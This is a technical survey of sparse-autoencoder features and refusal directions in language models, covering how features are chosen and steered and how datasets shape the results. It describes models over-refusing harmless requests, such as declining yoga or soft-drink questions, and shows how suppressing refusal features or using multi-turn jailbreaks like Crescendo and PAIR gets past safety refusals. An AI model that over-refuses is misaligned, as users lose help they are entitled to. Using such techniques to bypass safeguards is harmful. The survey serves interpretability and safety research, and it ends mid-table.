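# Sparse autoencoder features for controlling refusal and harmful output, and how they depend on the dataset

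## What sparse autoencoders and refusal directions are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers train SAEs on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The raw activity of such a model is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, but many of the directions in a trained SAE correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, an error in computer code or bomb-making. Raising or lowering a direction's strength while the model runs can change what the model writes, and since 2024 several groups have tried this to make models refuse more harmful requests or produce less harmful text. The results depend on the data used at more than one stage of this process.

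### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time, adds the result of a further computation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer *l* to the next, for the token at position *i*, as

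$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The running total *x* is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Each layer only adds to this total, so a vector that a researcher inserts partway through the model stays in it for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

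### How a sparse autoencoder works

The residual stream of a small model has a few thousand dimensions, far fewer than the number of concepts the model can handle. Two hypotheses explain how the concepts fit. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network holds more of these directions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes the resulting interference, in which a reading along one direction also picks up whatever is present along overlapping directions. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once.

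An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its encoder maps an activation *x* to a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list *z* is called the sparse code because nearly all of its entries are zero for any given token. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction $d_i$ that it writes to. Many papers use the term "latent" instead of "feature". The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

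Training needs no labels. The researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, collects activations, and adjusts the SAE to minimise a loss. In the version of Templeton and colleagues the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i\|_2 .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises every active feature, and the constant λ sets how heavily this term counts. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

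An L1 penalty reduces how strongly features activate as well as how many activate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. But every token then gets the same number of features, even if some tokens need more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* tokens, so the number can vary by token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

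Two numbers usually describe the quality of an SAE. One is L0, the average number of active features per token, which for a top-k SAE is *k*. The other is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. More active features make reconstruction easier, so lowering L0 tends to reduce explained variance. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 features active per token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

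Neither number measures whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be of no interest. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Large dictionaries can contain many dead features, which never activate. About 65% of the 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead over a sample of 10 million tokens.

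A feature learned by an SAE need not match a concept that the language model uses. Shi and colleagues list the known failures: an SAE may split one concept over several features, a specialised feature may activate in place of a general one in some contexts, and training again may produce different features. A feature that activates on refusals may therefore be only part of what produces them, and the model may still represent refusal even if the SAE has no clean refusal feature.

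### Steering by clamping

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. With an SAE the usual method is clamping. The researcher encodes the activation, sets the strength of one feature *j* to a chosen value *c*, decodes the edited code, and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\,z_j \leftarrow c} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - z_j)\, d_j .$$

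As the right-hand side shows, clamping with the error term in place only adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream. The multiple is the amount needed to bring the feature to *c* at that token.

A simple example has a residual stream with two coordinates and an SAE with three features and no biases. The feature directions are (1, 0) for video games, (0, 1) for refusal and (0.6, 0.8) for weapons. At one token of a question about weapons in a video game, the activation is (2.0, 0.5), and the encoder gives the three features strengths of 1.5, 0 and 0.5. The reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.1). Clamping the refusal feature to 4 changes the reconstruction to (1.8, 4.4). With the error added back, the next layer receives (2.0, 4.5), which is the original activation plus 4 × (0, 1). Without the error term, the next layer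 would receive (1.8, 4.4), and the model would lose a little information at every token for reasons unrelated to refusal.

The example also shows that clamping one feature can change the activation measured along another feature's direction. The refusal and weapons directions overlap, so a later layer that measures the activation along the weapons direction would get 2.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 before the clamp and 4.8 after it, even though the clamp did not change the weapons feature itself.

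Different papers use different scales for clamp values. Templeton and colleagues express *c* as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get an interesting effect, perhaps because related features that are normally active at the same time were left unchanged. At around 100 times the maximum, the model broke down, for example by repeating one token endlessly. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, set the raw activation to 10 or 12 in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model.

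A common variant skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, $x' = x + \alpha d_j$, regardless of how active the feature already is. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives this as the general form of feature steering. Other variants act only under certain conditions. The software described in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) can limit clamping to cases where the feature is already active or exceeds a threshold. It can also clamp a refusal feature when another feature crosses its threshold, so that a sign of a dangerous subject triggers refusal.

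### Refusal, over-refusal and the refusal direction

A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks. Training chat models to refuse harmful requests tends to make them refuse harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls it "exaggerated safety". In one of the paper's examples, a Llama 2 chat model was asked where to buy a can of coke and replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), that model fully refused 38% of the paper's 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

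Studies of steering need to measure both the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts refused, because a model that refused every prompt would score perfectly on the first and be useless. Papers also count refusals differently, which alone can cause small differences in their results. Arditi and colleagues look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", while O'Brien and colleagues use language models as judges and, on XSTest, count a partial refusal as a full one.

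The refusal direction is a way to control refusal that involves no SAE. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. At a given layer and token position, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t).$$

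They then added *r* to the residual stream, at one layer and at every token, while the models answered 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally complied now refused. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The effect appeared in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models' refusal of harmful requests also depended largely on this direction.

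Later work has found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and over-refusal. Many of these differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing context.

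A vector such as *r*, computed directly from activations, is a dense direction. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, usually for detection. For both, researchers must decide beforehand what to look for. An SAE learns its directions without labels, and researchers use labelled prompts only afterwards, to find the relevant feature among thousands or millions. Steering with a chosen feature is nearly the same as steering with *r*, since both add a vector to the residual stream, but the methods differ in which vector they add and how much work it takes to find.

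### Three places where a dataset enters

An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations a model produces on the SAE's training text, which may be general writing or conversation. The Pile is a large public collection of mostly English text from many kinds of source, FineWeb is a filtered collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of a million real conversations between people and chat models. The difference matters for refusal because refusals occur in a chat assistant's replies to users. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with passages from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They warn that these passages include none of the human-and-assistant dialogue on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, and so may show chat-related features poorly. O'Brien and colleagues raised the share of conversations in their training text and put every example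 into Phi-3 Mini's chat format, but they add that the best mixture is still unknown.

Researchers use labelled selection prompts to decide which features count as harm or refusal features, and test prompts to score the resulting control or detector. The same datasets often serve for both. *WildGuard* (2024) is a moderation model that recognises harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Its accompanying dataset, WildGuardMix, includes adversarial prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark for safety refusals. Joad and colleagues took prompts from it on topics including hate speech and help with crimes. CoCoNot covers reasons for not complying that go beyond safety, such as when a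 question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do.

One study can use all three kinds of data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their SAE on the chat-heavy mixture, took candidate features from the model's refusal of a single request, and compared those features on 250 prompts from the WildGuard test set. They then tested the steered model on the same WildGuard test set and on XSTest. If another study gets a different result, a change in any of the three kinds of data could be the reason.

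Some researchers hold that well-chosen features already give usable control over what a model refuses or writes. Others hold that the training text determines which features are available to control. Still others hold that simpler linear methods work better, as *AxBench* (2025) argues for steering in general. They disagree about whether the differences between dictionaries come from the training text or from size, random seed and model, and whether different sets of harmful prompts pick out the same features. They also disagree about whether feature steering can make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

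## How features tied to harm and refusal are found

An SAE's features are unlabeled, and even a small Gemma Scope SAE has about 16,000 of them at a single layer. Anyone who wants to steer refusal first has to narrow them to a handful of candidates. Researchers do this by reading the text that activates each feature, by comparing feature activations on harmful and harmless prompts, or by starting from the refusal direction. Each method needs different data, and each can pick features that have little to do with refusal.

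### Reading examples and labels

The simplest method, which needs no labelled prompts, is to run the model over a large body of text and read the passages on which a feature activates most strongly. Nobody can do this for every feature, so a stronger language model usually reads the passages and writes a short description of each feature. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes such descriptions for Gemma Scope, and researchers can search them for words such as "refusal" or "violence".

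The descriptions are not always accurate. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was most active on words about death, although its description mentions protests and law enforcement. Descriptions also depend on the passages given to the model that writes them. Joad and colleagues found that some features were described as being about harm when the passages were SORRY-Bench prompts, but about the limits of an AI's abilities when they were CoCoNot prompts.

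Even an accurate label describes only the text that activates a feature, which may reveal little about the feature's effect. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a causal search to find refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B. One is labelled as relating to advertising and promotional content, so a keyword search for refusal would have missed it. They recommend testing a feature's effect before reading its label.

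### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

Most studies start from two sets of labelled prompts, run the model on both, encode the activations with the SAE, and look for features that differ between the sets. The simplest score for feature *i* is the difference in mean activation:

$$s_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}.$$

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) ranked the features of Gemma 2 9B this way with only ten prompts per category. They measured activations at the last token before the reply and kept the top 250 features.

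A few extreme values can dominate a mean. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one feature has an activation of 60 on 2 of 32 harmful prompts, both about explosives, and 0 on the other 30. Its mean is 3.75. Another feature has an activation of 3 on 28 of the 32 prompts and 0 on the rest, so its mean is about 2.6. If neither is active on harmless prompts, the explosives feature ranks higher, although it is inactive on nearly all the harmful ones.

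The ranking can also pick up features that the model needs for other tasks. Yeo and colleagues tried a version that takes each feature's highest activation in each prompt and averages these values over prompts. When they suppressed the resulting features in Gemma 2 2B, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 62.2% to 23.2%.

Joad and colleagues instead compare firing rates, adapting a method that Ferrando and colleagues had developed for studying whether models recognise the names of people and things. A feature fires on a prompt if its activation is above zero at the last token before the reply, however strong the activation is. The score for feature *j* is

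$$\Delta_j = \frac{\text{refused harmful prompts on which } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all refused harmful prompts}} - \frac{\text{answered harmless prompts on which } j \text{ fires}}{\text{all answered harmless prompts}}.$$

They used 32 prompts of each kind and kept the ten highest-scoring features. Steering was unstable with fewer features and noisier with more.

Suppose a feature fires on 28 of 32 refused harmful prompts and on 2 of 32 answered harmless ones. Its score is 0.875 − 0.0625, or about 0.81, which would put it near the top of most rankings. Now suppose the researcher keeps the harmless prompts but replaces the harmful ones with another set, such as requests for legal advice. If the feature fires on 6 of the 32 new prompts, its score falls to 0.1875 − 0.0625, or about 0.13. At least ten of the thousands of other features will probably score higher, pushing it out of the top ten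 even though the model and the SAE haven't changed. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that recurred across their eleven prompt sets and a larger group that appeared in only one or a few.

SORRY-Bench and CoCoNot have no matching harmless prompts, so Joad and colleagues took theirs from WildGuardMix. A feature that responds to the style of one dataset could therefore score well without responding to harm. A feature that detects harm would also get the same score as one that produces refusals, because the model refused every harmful prompt in the comparison and answered every harmless one. Telling the two apart requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Joad and colleagues included such prompts when they tested steering, but not when they selected features.

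The method needs little data, at least for detection. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same score to find features that fire more often on toxic text than on clean text, counting a feature as firing if it is active anywhere in the text. The Qwen team began with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples per language, and a tenth of that data gave about 99% of the classification performance.

A feature that detects a concept well can still be a poor choice for steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four rules for ranking features, including mean activation and firing rate, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The tasks were changing the sentiment of text, making it less toxic, and handling conflicts between sources of knowledge. Steering with more of the top-ranked features helped at first, but success then levelled off or fell. In another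 test, they kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100.

They attribute this partly to feature splitting. When an SAE splits a concept into several features, one may rank high and another low, although both are useful for steering. They therefore add features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. With the mean-activation ranking, this raised the success rate at reducing toxicity from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B but made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B. None of the tasks involved refusal, so it is unclear how much less effective refusal steering is when it uses only the ten top-ranked features.

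### Starting from the refusal direction

Another approach is to break down the refusal direction, which is already known to control refusal, into SAE features. Feeding the direction straight into the SAE's encoder gives misleading results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, did this in Gemma 2 2B with a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. Like the refusal direction, this vector is a difference between average activations. Four of its five strongest features were also among the five strongest for a vector of zeros. The top feature had a strength of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros.

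The encoder's biases cause this. Training sets them to offset components that are present in ordinary activations whatever the text. Subtracting one average activation from another removes these components, so the biases, with nothing left to offset, switch features on by themselves. Making the vector longer does not restore the components.

A difference vector can also contain negative amounts of a feature, but an SAE cannot assign negative strengths. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the desired behaviour, and the encoder sets such features to zero. A negative amount of one feature can also show up as a positive amount of another that points the opposite way. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, two features had a cosine similarity of −0.82, and the encoder activated the one that was almost never active on the prompts.

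Gradient pursuit searches the dictionary for a few feature directions whose weighted sum approximates the target vector, without using the encoder. In 2024, researchers used it to rebuild a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini from two features. Both features looked related to refusal, judging by their top-activating examples. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model suppressed refusals at least as well as removing the original. However, the test used only 100 samples and one safety classifier, and the results got worse when the researchers used more features.

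Mayne and colleagues suggest that another solution is to encode the two sets of activations separately and subtract the results. The encoder then receives ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. This is the same calculation as the difference in mean activation, so it depends on the prompts in the same way. In Phi-3 Mini, this method and gradient pursuit ranked the same two features highest.

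Decomposition shows which features make up the refusal direction at one layer, but it cannot show what in the prompt led the model to produce that direction. Lee and colleagues traced this backwards in Gemma 2 2B. They measured how far the activation at layer 15, at the last token before the reply, points along the refusal direction *r*. They then computed the gradient of this quantity with respect to the activations at layer 5 and compared it with each layer-5 feature's direction:

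$$S_j = \sum_{t} d_j \cdot \nabla_{x_t^{(5)}}\!\left(r \cdot x_{\text{last}}^{(15)}\right).$$

The sum is over the tokens of the prompt. A high score means that adding a little of feature *j* at layer 5 should strengthen the refusal signal at layer 15. The method needs only the refusal direction and one prompt.

Lee and colleagues wrote three prompts that the model answered but seemed close to refusing. The prompts asked for a strategy for hugging someone, help with a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The top features for the hugging prompt included sexual content and domination. Those for the laboratory prompt included death and infectious disease, and those for the payment prompt included scams and concealment. Adding one of these features to the prompt tokens, usually at its maximum known activation, made the model refuse, and the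 refusals matched the feature. With the infectious disease feature, for example, the model declined because the experiment might involve a dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal.

These tests show that adding the features can cause refusal, but not that the same features cause the model's ordinary refusals, because the model had answered all three prompts. The score also does not account for how active a feature was initially, and a gradient only predicts the effect of small changes. Lee and colleagues add that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and that three handwritten prompts are not representative.

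### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo and colleagues combined the refusal direction with a causal test. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and a similar collection called Llama Scope. These SAEs were trained on activations from the base models, before chat training. At each layer, the researchers kept the ten features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They then ranked these candidates by attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if a feature's activation were replaced with its value from a run where the model complies.

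Refusals in these models usually begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", so the measure of compliance *m* is the probability of a compliant first token minus the probability of "I". Replacing every feature in turn would take too many runs. Attribution patching therefore uses a gradient to approximate the effect:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\left(z_i^{\text{comply}} - z_i^{\text{refuse}}\right).$$

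Yeo and colleagues got the compliant values by running the same harmful prompt with the refusal direction removed. They averaged each feature's effect over the prompt's tokens and kept 20 features.

Yeo and colleagues tested the selection by multiplying the activations of these features by −3 in Gemma and −1 in Llama, then giving the models 100 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks. A classifier checked whether the replies were harmful, since a search for refusal phrases would count endless repetition of "the" as compliance. The combined search found features that controlled refusal in both models. Choosing features by similarity to the refusal direction alone worked in Llama but failed in Gemma. Attribution patching alone did poorly, and in Gemma it favoured features for creativity and programming syntax, probably because it uses only the first token of the reply. Suppressing the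 features from the combined search did little damage to performance on other tasks. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.1 points, and Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions fell by 4.1 points. Yeo and colleagues selected the features on the same prompts they used for this test, so the result does not show how well a fixed set of features would work on new requests.

Yeo and colleagues then searched for features separately within seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers call these refusal features and the category-specific ones harm features. Suppressing the refusal features led to many more harmful replies than suppressing a category's harm features, even on requests from that category. In Llama, suppressing only the harm features had little effect.

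The harm features seem to work largely by activating the refusal features. When Yeo and colleagues reversed the harm features, the refusal features' activation fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Harm features tend to respond to words in the request, such as "overdosing", while refusal features tend to be most active on the chat-format tokens at the end of the prompt.

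This distinction helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model complies. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests with plainly worded versions that the models refused.

| Drop in activation compared with the plain request | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
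| Harm features, successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |
| Harm features, failed jailbreaks | 30% | 5% |

In Llama, most of the harm signal remained after a successful jailbreak, while the refusal signal weakened. In Gemma, both signals fell substantially, so they are less clearly separate.

Yeo and colleagues also trained classifiers on plain prompts and tested them on a mixture of plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. A classifier that used only the refusal features scored 0.86 in Gemma and 0.75 in Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for a linear probe on the full activations. But this test counts a jailbreak as correctly classified if the classifier groups it with the harmless prompts, because the model did not refuse it. The probe scored 0.03 on jailbreaks in Llama because it labelled nearly all of them harmful, which is wrong as a prediction of refusal but is what a developer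 would want from a filter for harmful requests.

A working definition separates harm features from refusal features, so a feature that detected harm in general would appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal feature. The search may also miss harm features that point away from the refusal direction, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why a harm feature may not change behaviour

A feature can respond reliably to harmful requests and still have no effect when amplified, because later layers may make little use of it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which make particular words more likely. For each feature, they find the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The input score is high if those tokens are also the ones that activate the feature. The output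 score is high if amplifying the feature after a neutral opening, "In my experience,", makes those tokens more likely.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features had both high input scores and high output scores. One input feature, which responds to the word "primary", did not steer the text towards its concept at moderate strengths. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". An output feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair at the right strength. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones.

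A feature with a low output score can still affect refusal. Lee and colleagues' features were at layer 5, where output scores are usually near zero, but adding them still caused refusals because later layers turned a sign of fraud or disease into a refusal. A harm feature can therefore work indirectly, and the only way to find out whether it affects refusal is to measure refusal itself.

Testing a feature by removing it can also miss its role in refusal. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. If one of these backup features takes over, the model keeps refusing even though the removed feature normally contributes to refusal.

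Convincing causal evidence therefore requires removing features, amplifying them, and comparing both results with those for random features. Khindkar and Povarova ran these tests in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the 250 features that best separated harmful from ordinary prompts cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%. The model still refused every request about itself, such as a request for its system prompt, and removing random features changed nothing. Amplifying the 250 features made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, including one about learning Spanish, while amplifying random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. So the features contribute to refusal but only partly control it.

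The drop to 55% comes from a classifier that detects refusal phrases. When a language model instead rated compliance from 0 to 5, the average rose by only 0.85, so many replies that no longer sounded like refusals still gave limited help. These removal tests used at most 20 prompts per category.

### Safety features in reward models

Selection by contrast also works on reward models, which score a chat model's replies during training and so influence which replies it learns to give. A reward model learns from preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They trained an SAE on each reward model's activations, first from general web text and then from the last token of every sentence in the preference data.

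For each feature they added up the activations over all chosen replies, $h_i^+$, and over all rejected ones, $h_i^-$. The contrast score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where *C* is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features and prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Chosen and rejected replies can differ in ways unrelated to safety, so GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and 32 features with the highest rating remained. The ratings do not settle what a feature does. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, yet its score of 0.59 means that it was more active in the chosen replies. It may respond to discussion of harm, including replies that condemn it.

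Shi, Xie and colleagues used the features to find the training pairs in which the chosen reply was most clearly safer than the rejected one. They swapped the labels of the top 5% and trained a new 1B reward model. The safety score on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the score for ordinary chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Swapping a random 5% left the safety score at 92.8. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature-based safety scores raised the benchmark safety score to 94.2, compared with 93.0 for random removal. These experiments show that the features identify pairs that matter for learning safety, but they did not test steering a model with the features.

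The SAE's training data also affected the result. Swapping the top 0.5% of pairs lowered the safety score to 91.1 when the SAE was trained only on general web text, and to 83.1 when it was further trained on the preference data.

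## The case for steering refusal with a single feature

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on example conversations, which changes its weights. Fine-tuning is expensive, and developers have to repeat it whenever they want the model to refuse more or less. The fine-tuned model also tends to miss harmful requests unlike its training examples, such as disguised requests and requests that build up over a long conversation. O'Brien and colleagues proposed SAE steering to strengthen refusal without changing the weights. An operator clamps one refusal feature to a chosen value while the model runs. That value controls how much more the model refuses, and the operator can remove the clamp at any time.

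Supporters also expect the method to need less labelled data than computing a refusal direction. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, workshop poster, July 2025) reports that a single prompt was enough to find refusal features, without another model to describe them, and that the clamp value controls how readily the model refuses. *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts* (Bhargav and Zhu, 2025) also presents feature steering as an alternative to adjusting weights, which is expensive.

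Most of the evidence comes from a study that O'Brien and colleagues published in November 2024 and revised in May 2025. They found that steering with a single feature made a model much harder to jailbreak but had large drawbacks.

### Finding the feature

O'Brien and colleagues chose Phi-3 Mini because it was capable for its size and Microsoft had already given it extensive safety training, so any gain from steering would be in addition to that. They trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream at every sixth layer and kept the one at layer 6, which had by far the lowest training loss. It has 24,576 features, of which 32 are active per token. Training on about 2 billion tokens took around a week on one Nvidia A100 chip. The method avoids retraining the language model but still requires training an SAE for it.

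O'Brien and colleagues looked for candidate features by asking the model how to make a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers then steered with each of these features separately on a random sample of 250 prompts from the WildGuard test set and counted refusals. Without steering, the model refused 58% of the unsafe prompts. Steering with feature 22373 raised this to 97%, and steering with feature 20528 raised it to 84%.

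Only 13 of the 52 features raised the refusal rate, four of them by less than a percentage point, and many of the others lowered it. This is a rough control, showing that clamping a feature does not produce more refusals merely because the feature is active during a refusal.

O'Brien and colleagues searched for features that made the model refuse unsafe prompts, without considering their effect on safe ones. In the sample, steering with feature 22373 raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 65%, while feature 20528 raised them to 18%. Without steering, the model's refusal rate was about 52 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. This gap grew to 66 points with feature 20528 and shrank to 32 with feature 22373. The researchers still used 22373 for their main experiments, so their headline results are for the strongest feature they found rather than the most selective.

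The claim that one prompt is enough also needs qualifying, because the search used one prompt to find candidate features but 250 labelled prompts to choose among them. That is still a small number, though more than the 64 that Joad and colleagues used to rank features by firing rate.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

In the main experiments, clamping feature 22373 to 10 raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts in the WildGuard test set from 58% to 91%, and clamping it to 12 raised the rate to 96%. The unsafe prompts in XSTest are plainly worded, so the unsteered model already refused 90.5% of them. Clamping the feature to 12 raised this to 94%.

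A harder test used Crescendo, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. GPT-4o played the attacker, starting with innocent questions, such as ones about the history of the Molotov cocktail, and moving gradually towards instructions for making one. It had ten turns to succeed and could go back and try another route when the model refused. Over five harmful goals, with 90 to 110 conversations each, the attack's average success rate fell from 56% to 43% at a clamp of 10. At 12 it was still 33%, although the model refused nearly every unsafe WildGuard prompt at that setting.

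O'Brien and colleagues also tested Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which one language model writes a disguised request, another judges the reply, and the first rewrites the request in response. PAIR succeeded 91% of the time against the unsteered model, 82% at a clamp of 6, 41% at a clamp of 10, and 10% at a clamp of 12. The feature's effect extended well beyond Molotov cocktails, the subject that had supplied the candidate features. Among the five goals tested, success fell from 97% to 6% for the Molotov cocktail request and from 97% to 7% for a malware guide request.

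O'Brien and colleagues compared feature steering with two other methods. In the first, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to act responsibly and to refuse further interaction with users who keep trying to get around its safety instructions. The second, Post-hoc Attention Steering (PASTA), adjusts some of the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, so that the model gives more attention to a highlighted passage. They highlighted the same system prompt and adjusted 64 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,024 heads.

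With the system prompt alone, the model refused 69.5% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, well below the rates with the clamped feature. With PASTA it refused about 92%, roughly the same as with the feature clamped at 10, but PASTA barely reduced the success of Crescendo. All the methods increased refusals of safe prompts. The system prompt affected the model's performance at other tasks much less than either kind of steering did.

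It is unclear whether the system prompt or the feature defends better against multi-turn attacks. In the study's main comparison, Crescendo succeeded 29% of the time against the model with the system prompt, which would make the prompt slightly better than the feature at 12 and far less damaging. An appendix instead reports 71% for the system prompt, which is worse than no defence. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Crescendo's drop from 56% to 33% is uncertain for the same reason, but the drop in PAIR's success is too large for judging errors to explain easily.

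### Over-refusal and lost accuracy

The same clamps made the model refuse many safe prompts and answer ordinary questions less accurately. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four options each, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% |
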